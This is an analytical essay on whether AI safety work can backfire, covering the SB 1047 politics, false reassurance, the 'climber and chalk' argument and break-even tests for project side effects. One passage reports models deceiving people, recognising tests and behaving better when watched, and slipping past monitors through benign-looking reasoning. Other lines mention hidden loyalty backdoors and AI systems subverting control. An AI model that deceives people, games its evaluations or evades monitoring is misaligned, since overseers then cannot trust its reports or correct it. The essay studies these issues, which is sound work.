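In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. An advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

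The opponents then became better organised. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, though the Senate removed it 99 to 1. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

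Someone who assessed SB 1047 at that point could reasonably have called it a backfire, since its supporters had no law and faced opponents with a large campaign fund. A month later, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, which required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. After the midterm elections of November 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in Transformer, concluded that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly, that groups favouring AI safety had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature.

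So the bill's effect seemed bad in the autumn of 2024, worse the next summer, and possibly good by the end of 2026. But the bill didn't necessarily cause all of these events. Andreessen Horowitz had already helped fund a similar group for the cryptocurrency industry, and might have set one up for AI as soon as any serious regulation seemed likely. The election results also had other causes, since candidates campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, none of which had much to do with SB 1047. The bill may have brought forward a fight that was coming anyway, and nobody has shown which side gained from having it early.

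The backlash was foreseeable. Companies often resist laws that could cost them money, and in early 2024, while SB 1047 was still new, the cryptocurrency group spent about $10 million against a Senate candidate in California. It would have been much harder to foresee that an expensive campaign for the AI industry would do badly two years later. An advocate in 2024 could therefore have predicted one of the bill's main indirect effects without knowing whether it would help or hurt.

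### False reassurance

A safety measure can also do harm by making people think they are safer than they are. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, discussed this in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. His example was research on detecting and stopping AI systems that scheme against their makers. The research might work but leave people thinking they have solved more of the problem than they have, so they move on to other things. Or it might fail after drawing everyone away from an approach that would have succeeded.

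The July test is the closest thing to an observed case. According to AISI's report, it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as intended) needed explicit instructions to avoid harming outsiders. The institute had relied to some extent on other people's safety work, which was less reliable than it seemed.

There are also signs that tests and monitoring can mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed similar behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, attacked less in their tests, but they think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of some comparisons because it recognised simulations too often. A model can also do well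 on one test and badly elsewhere. Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a stranger two months after The Next Web reported the perfect scores on the blackmail test.

None of this shows that a developer has released a dangerous model because a safety test reassured it. Showing that would require records of the decision and a good estimate of what the developer would have done without the test. The alternative to an imperfect test is often no test. False reassurance, like risk compensation, does the most damage when a company or government would otherwise have waited.

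### Helping the wrong people control AI

Even a safety technique that works perfectly might help the wrong person. If researchers learn to make an AI system reliably obey its owner, a dictator or an ambitious executive could use the system to seize power. Karnofsky worries about both AI takeovers and human ones, and thinks reducing one danger can increase the other. A human ruler might also be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering deliberately.

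The same conflict arises in policy. Having few developers and strict rules about who can use powerful chips helps if the main danger is an AI that escapes control, but spreading the technology widely helps if the main danger is a small group using AI to dominate everyone else. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, warned in 2025 that many plans for preventing an AI catastrophe rely on tight central control. Karnofsky thinks almost any policy moves the world in one direction or the other, so it has a chance approaching 50% of doing harm. He is also sceptical of giving a government new powers just in case, because nobody knows who will be in charge when it uses them.

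Some work reduces both dangers. Karnofsky favours protecting models from sabotage, including hidden instructions that make a model loyal to one person or to another AI. If seven of ten companies have compromised models, the world still benefits from the three reliable ones. But protection against theft does little good until nearly every company has it, because a thief who can't steal from one company can steal a similar model from another.

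His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that protecting models from sabotage could have a side effect too. Some writers hope that China and the United States will avoid an arms race because each fears the other has sabotaged its models, and better protection would remove that fear. Karnofsky replied that frightened governments might race anyway, since each would expect the other to take the risk. Neither had evidence for how governments would behave.

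### Karnofsky's odds

Wiblin asked how confident anyone can be that a well-chosen AI safety project will do more good than harm. He guessed that, looking back in 20 to 50 years, the odds might be 60 to 40 for work such as improving alignment or security, though he thought most of it would make no difference. Karnofsky mostly agreed that better odds are reasonable at a small scope, but he thought the chance of a good effect on the whole long-run future was even closer to 50% than 51% is. He still considers AI probably the most important cause to work on. His wife co-founded Anthropic, which gives him an interest in that view, but his doubts about his own field don't obviously serve that interest.

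The field as a whole can have much better odds of helping than any single project. Suppose every project has a 51% chance of helping and all are the same size. If their results are independent, the chance that helpful projects outnumber harmful ones is about 54% for 100 projects and about 98% for 10,000. Karnofsky accepts this reasoning and thinks that doubling all the work in the field would have better odds than 51 to 49. But the reasoning depends on the projects failing for different reasons. If they all help companies build more capable AI sooner, and that turns out to matter most, adding projects makes the total effect larger without making it any more likely to be good.

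### The climber and the chalk

The most general argument against safety work comes from the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024). In *AI Safety*, they imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so she will fall from a greater height. It would be better to refuse and let her break a few bones now instead of dying later.

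They apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. (They suggest counting as a failure any event in which AI directly kills 10,000 people or more.)
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
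- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that we shouldn't provide safety measures, because they let an AI system last longer, and become more powerful, before it fails. They present the argument as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is false. This differs from risk compensation because nobody has to respond to the measures by taking more risk. They don't extend the argument to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

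An invented example illustrates the argument. Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, a failure in the second year 2 units, and so on. Without safety measures, the chance of failure each year is 50%, so the first failure comes in year two on average and the expected damage is 2 units. Safety measures that halve the yearly chance to 25% delay the first failure to year four on average, which raises the expected damage to 4 units.

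The result depends heavily on the first premise. If the measures also create a probability *q* that AI never fails at all, and otherwise leave the average at 4, the expected damage is

4 × (1 − *q*),

which is less than 2 when *q* is above 50%. Optimists, as Cappelen and colleagues call them, therefore reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can always keep up with the dangers of AI. They argue that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires extreme precision, while a powerful system can do damage almost at random. Even if safety measures match the dangers on average, they will sometimes fall short.

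These are good reasons to expect that the risk will never reach zero, but safety measures can still help if they keep reducing it. Suppose the measures cut the first year's risk to 25% and then halve it every year. The risk never reaches zero, but the chance of never failing is about 58%, and the expected damage is about 0.75 units, compared with 2 units without any measures. If the possible damage grows much faster than this example assumes, as Cappelen and colleagues think it may, safety has to improve faster too.

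Another reply is that we could make the failure less harmful, for instance by putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such measures face the same practical limits, and may also change when the failure happens. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure certain to come in year 4 does 16 units of damage. One equally likely to come in year 2 or year 6 does an average of (4 + 36)/2, or 20 units, although its average date is also year 4. They concede that some measures escape this problem. Handles fixed to the cliff, for example, would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall.

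The remaining replies concern the total outcome, not just the first failure. In one, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it is plainly right, even though it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly. Cappelen and colleagues agree but doubt that AI is like this case, because a small early AI disaster might lead people to guard against larger ones, just as the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

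That answer is plausible, but it also suggests which safety work to prefer. People can learn from failures that kill nobody, and testing is a deliberate search for such failures. Good tests make failures happen earlier, while they are small, whereas the third premise is about measures that postpone them. The July incident, in which a model failed badly and a maintainer refused its code, fell far short of the 10,000-death standard for a disaster, yet it led AISI to tighten its controls. The argument is a stronger objection to repairs that keep a system running without revealing why it went wrong.

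It also gives the onlooker only two choices, to hand over the chalk or refuse it. But someone who is sure the climber will fall could instead try to talk her down. For AI, that would mean stopping development before it becomes dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as one policy their argument might support.

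## How should an AI safety project be checked for side effects?

AI safety researchers and their funders already have some ways to check a project for side effects before it goes ahead, but most of these checks catch only one kind.

### Does it improve safety more than capability?

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes the most exact test for technical research. A researcher measures how much a new method improves performance on a safety goal, such as detecting unusual inputs, and whether it also improves general abilities, such as accuracy at ordinary image recognition. Hendrycks and Mazeika call a gain in general abilities a capabilities externality. Because more capable models can be safer or more dangerous, Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve safety relative to capabilities, preferably without changing capabilities.

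Truthfulness is one of their examples. A truthful model has to be accurate, honest, and no more confident than it should be. Making a model more accurate makes it more capable in general, so they suggest making it more honest and less overconfident instead. They also warned, in June 2022, that training models on users' preferences can make them generally more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. Applying the test therefore identified this side effect of feedback training five months before ChatGPT came out, but years after Christiano's team had developed the method.

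People can't reliably do this test in their heads. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would track general capability. For example, many researchers treat satisfying human preferences as a safety goal, but they found that chat models' scores on one popular benchmark for it had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. For comparison, mathematics scores on America's two main college entrance exams have a correlation of 0.82. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who designs a safety benchmark measure and report its correlation with capability.

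The test covers only what a method does to a model, so it can't be used on a political campaign. It can also miss side effects of technical work, because a method that adds nothing to a model's abilities can still speed up AI by fixing the fault that was delaying a release, as Dai fears, or lead a company to take more risks elsewhere.

### Does the safeguard arrive before the danger?

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make people safer. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) take climate policy as their model, because advancing low-emission technologies can limit the harm from other technologies. They suggest advancing technologies that defend against a danger, make a risky technology safer or replace it.

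This approach identifies harms that depend on when a technology arrives. For example, a model that finds flaws in software does less damage if programmers have already used a similar model to fix those flaws. But the approach is useful only to people who can both foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and they express no more confidence in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024). They offer the approach as a way to generate options, which people would then have to assess more broadly.

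### Who decides?

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate what it calls the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act for everybody, the most optimistic person decides, even if all of them mean well.

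In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of a project, with independent errors, and go ahead if the estimate is positive. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the project's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking the project is good. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

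People can avoid the unilateralist's curse by sharing what they know, requiring stronger evidence than they would if they were deciding alone, or letting the group decide. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if their estimate of the project's value is above 1. With five people, the harmful project has a 58% chance of going ahead if anyone can start it, and a 3% chance if a majority has to agree.

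The curse is a good argument for review before publication, because any researcher can publish a technique and nobody can recall it. Biologists have taken similar precautions. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. In the early 2000s, after some people worried that two studies could help the makers of biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers.

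Reviewers can catch mistakes that authors are too enthusiastic to notice. But the 3% figure depends on people making independent errors, and reviewers from one small field may all overlook the same thing. Giving each reviewer a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic reviewer then decides. In the same model, five reviewers with vetoes have a 58% chance of blocking a project with a true value of +1.

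Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who did harm, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse partly offset that hostility. Their advice is most convincing for actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing rabbits or publishing a technique.

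### What funders ask

Some funders ask about side effects directly. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes how a fund for reducing AI risk tries to screen out work that might significantly speed up AI or make dangerous AI look safe. One manager scores each application from −5 to +5, other managers add their own scores, and the fund approves applications that average above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Averaging prevents the most optimistic manager from deciding alone, although a rejected applicant can still try another fund. But a project could still pass when one manager expects it to do harm, since three scores of +5 and one of −2 average 3.25.

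The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* covers whether a project might contribute to more dangerous systems, whether the applicants are managing that risk, and how likely it is that somebody else would soon do very similar work. If that is likely, the project will do less good than it seems to, but also less harm. The skills that help AI systems cooperate can also help them deceive and threaten, so the foundation prefers research that advances cooperation more than it advances deception and threats. AISF, another funder, requires cybersecurity applicants to explain how they would handle dangerous findings, including unexpected ones.

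Other funders concentrate on the benefits. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research. It asked promising applicants for their research plans, organisational structure, timeline and budget. The list didn't include side effects, though staff discussed their main concerns with applicants for larger grants.

Asking applicants about side effects makes them think about the problem. But nearly every useful project carries some risk of speeding up AI, so a funder also needs a way to judge how much risk is acceptable.

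### A break-even test

Suppose a project lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by *a* percentage points but brings powerful AI forward by *t* months. If each lost month raises the probability by *b* percentage points, the lost months add *b* × *t* to the risk. The net reduction in risk is

*a* − *bt*,

so the project helps only if *a* is greater than *bt*.

In an invented example, a project lowers the risk by 0.05 points but brings AI forward by a quarter of a month, and each lost month adds 0.1 points. The acceleration therefore adds 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025 points, which leaves a net reduction of 0.025. The two effects would cancel out at an acceleration of *a*/*b*, or half a month, so the project's backers only need to know whether it speeds up AI by more or less than that.

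The value of *b* depends on which month is lost, and Christiano thinks it is highest when AI is close to being dangerous. Counting dangers other than AI, *b* could be negative. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that another year's delay would probably lower the total risk to humanity, but that a delay of centuries would not, because at some point the yearly danger from other new technologies would exceed the reduction in AI risk from another year of safety research.

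In practice, people know these inputs only as ranges. The table gives invented ranges for one project and shows how better evidence would change the result. All figures except the months are in percentage points.

| | Direct benefit (*a*) | Months lost (*t*) | Cost of each month (*b*) | Net reduction, worst case | Net reduction, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ranges | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.2 | −0.08 | +0.08 |
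| Better evidence on *b* | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.1 | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| Better evidence on *t* | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.2 | +0.01 | +0.08 |

With the initial ranges, nobody can tell whether the project helps. Showing that it speeds up AI by at most a day or two would answer that question, but better evidence on the harm per month of speedup would not. The project's backers should therefore study how much it speeds up AI before they argue about how much harm a month of speedup does.

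The worst case may also be too pessimistic, because it combines the smallest benefit with the largest acceleration. A technique that companies ignore will neither make AI much safer nor speed it up much. If both effects grow in proportion to the number of companies that adopt the technique, adoption changes the size of the net effect but not its sign, which depends on whether *a*/*t* is greater than *b*.

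A fuller test also has to include race effects and backfire. Let *r* be the risk added when developers drop other precautions in response to the project, either to keep up with rivals or because they feel safer. Let *q* be the chance that the project backfires, and *h* the amount by which it then raises the risk. The net reduction becomes

(1 − *q*)*a* − *qh* − *bt* − *r*.

Suppose *a*, *b* and *t* are as in the first example, *r* is 0.005, *h* is 0.1 and *q* is 10%. The result is

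0.045 − 0.01 − 0.025 − 0.005 = +0.005.

If the chance of backfire is above about 13%, the project does more harm than good. A race can also make AI arrive sooner, but that effect should be counted only in *t*, because counting it again in *r* would exaggerate the harm.

### Deciding in advance what would stop a project

Such estimates are only as reliable as the evidence behind them, and the people who make them usually want the project to go ahead. To guard against this bias, they can write down a comparison case, an observable indicator, a review date, and a result that would stop the project for each suspected side effect. They should choose that result before they start, because people who have spent a year on a project can easily explain away bad results.

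Certain events, as well as set dates, should trigger a review. A rule requiring AISI to reconsider internet access for each new model might have prevented the July 2026 incident.

Funders can enforce stopping rules by paying in instalments. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) lets the institute pay for larger projects this way, with each instalment depending on reaching earlier milestones. A funder could also make the next instalment depend on side effects.

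Some of the best indicators are private, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect confidential reports from companies on things like how they divide their computing power and how often AI systems subvert human control, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. They warn that no single measure is reliable, so people should look at several together. For example, they would worry if companies were using AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more errors in its work.

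### Publishing a training method

Suppose researchers have found a way to train models to be more honest and want to publish it. They could set out their checks like this.

| Side effect | Comparison case | Indicator | Date for review | Result that would stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | The same model trained without the method | Computing power needed to reach a given level of general ability | After a small trial, and again after a larger one | Months lost exceed *a*/*b* |
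| Race effect | Companies without early access to the method | Time spent on safety testing before a release | After six months of early access | Companies with access cut their testing and the others don't |
| Backfire | A model trained with the older method | Deception on tests that the researchers didn't use in training | Before anyone outside gets access | The new method leaves more deception undetected |

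The researchers can roughly convert their measurement of acceleration into months. Suppose the method lets a developer reach the same general ability with 5% less computing power, and the computing power behind the best models doubles every six months (both figures are invented). The time saved is

6 × log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.44 months,

which is just under the half-month limit in the first example. This overstates the acceleration if developers would soon have found something as good. It understates it if the method turns a model that companies can't sell into a popular product, which was Habryka's complaint about feedback training.

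The race effect is much harder to check. Only a handful of companies lead the field, they differ in many ways, and one of them might shorten its testing for reasons unrelated to the method. Early access also partly releases the method, since employees talk and change jobs. But the researchers have to look for these effects before publication, because they can't stop them afterwards.

### Campaigning for a law

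A campaign for a law that requires safety testing has a different pattern of risks. The law may delay AI, in which case *t* is negative and the change in timing helps. The main dangers are that developers move to places with weaker rules and that opponents use the campaign to weaken existing laws. Suppose the campaign would lower the risk by 0.05 points if it worked and delay AI by a tenth of a month, with each month again worth 0.1 points. If there is a 20% chance that it backfires and adds 0.1 points, and the race effect adds 0.02, the net reduction is

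0.04 − 0.02 + 0.01 − 0.02 = +0.01.

Here the campaigners would learn most by studying the race effect and the chance of a backlash.

The comparison is difficult because places that pass AI laws may already be more worried about AI than places that don't. If the law covers only developers above a certain size, the campaigners could compare companies just above the limit with those just below it, though there may be very few of either. To look for acceleration, they could check whether companies hurry to release models before the law takes effect. For race effects, they could record how many companies move their training elsewhere and whether those companies keep the same safeguards. For a backfire, they could watch for a serious attempt to repeal or override existing safety laws.

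The end of each legislative session is a natural time to review a campaign, but deciding when to stop one is harder. A rule to give up once either house of Congress voted to override state AI laws would have ended campaigns in California in May 2025, four months before the state passed its narrower law. A rule to pause after the House vote and stop only if the Senate agreed would have avoided that false alarm. Campaigners can wait for a clearer signal because they can stop at any time and a legislature can repeal a bad law, although stopping or repealing might not undo a backlash.

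The unilateralist's curse also works differently here, because one researcher can publish a method, but passing a law takes many people, and a single governor can veto it, as Newsom did with SB 1047. A single campaign group can still provoke a backlash, so groups have good reason to consult one another before they start.

### Objections to checking

Checking takes time, and AI companies will keep working in the meantime. Whether a check is worth the delay depends mainly on how likely it is to change the decision. Suppose a project is equally likely to lower the risk by 0.04 points or raise it by 0.03. Going ahead without a check lowers the risk by 0.005 points on average. A perfect check that stopped the harmful version would increase the average reduction to 0.02 points, so it would be worth doing unless the delay destroyed three-quarters of the project's benefit. But if the chance of harm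 is only 5%, the same check is worth doing only if the delay destroys less than about 4% of the benefit. Real checks are imperfect, so they justify less delay than these figures suggest. A small, low-risk project may need only an hour's thought and a second opinion.

Doing nothing also has side effects. If a company is going to release a model anyway, researchers who withhold a safety technique may avoid some acceleration, but they also leave the model more dangerous. The formula covers this, because the net reduction from going ahead is what people lose by refusing. But reviewers tend to be blamed for approving harmful projects and not for blocking good ones. A review board should therefore record what it refuses and check later whether someone else did the work and what happened.

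The most serious objection is that hardly any project could prove it is safe. A board that insisted on a positive result even in the worst case would have rejected the project in the table of ranges until it had better evidence on acceleration, and that evidence will be weaker for most real projects. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that it is a mistake to require all safety research to prevent a specific failure directly, since budgets, incentives and a company's attitude to safety also contribute to accidents. But allowing every project until somebody proves harm is no better, because that rule would have allowed the release of the thistle weevil despite the warning from its tests.

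Under a reasonable standard, a project would need more evidence if it is hard to reverse, if it is large, or if an easy test could reveal the harm. The honesty researchers would have to measure their method's effect on general ability, which might take a few weeks, but they would not have to predict how every government will respond.

### The same standard for ecology and AI

Delon and Purves demand predictive models before any large intervention in nature. The equivalent for AI would be a model of how companies, governments and voters will all respond to a safety project. Nobody has such a model, so applying the demand equally would stop most ambitious work in both fields. If a funder accepts a narrower test for AI, Graham's parity argument implies that ecologists should be able to use one too.

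If both fields were held to the same standard, they would have to test for the most likely harms first. Weed researchers start with a weed's closest relatives, and an AI researcher can similarly start with the general abilities most closely related to a safety goal, such as accuracy for truthfulness. Both fields would also have to start small where possible and keep looking for harm after the project has achieved its aim, which conservationists often fail to do on islands.

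The same standard can lead to different decisions. A city could fit patterned glass to some of its buildings, track the birds that would otherwise have hit the windows, and remove the glass if those birds ended up suffering more. This would carry little risk and fill an evidence gap that Graham identified. Releasing a gene drive, which might spread through a whole species, would need far stronger evidence beforehand, as would publishing a training method that any developer could copy.
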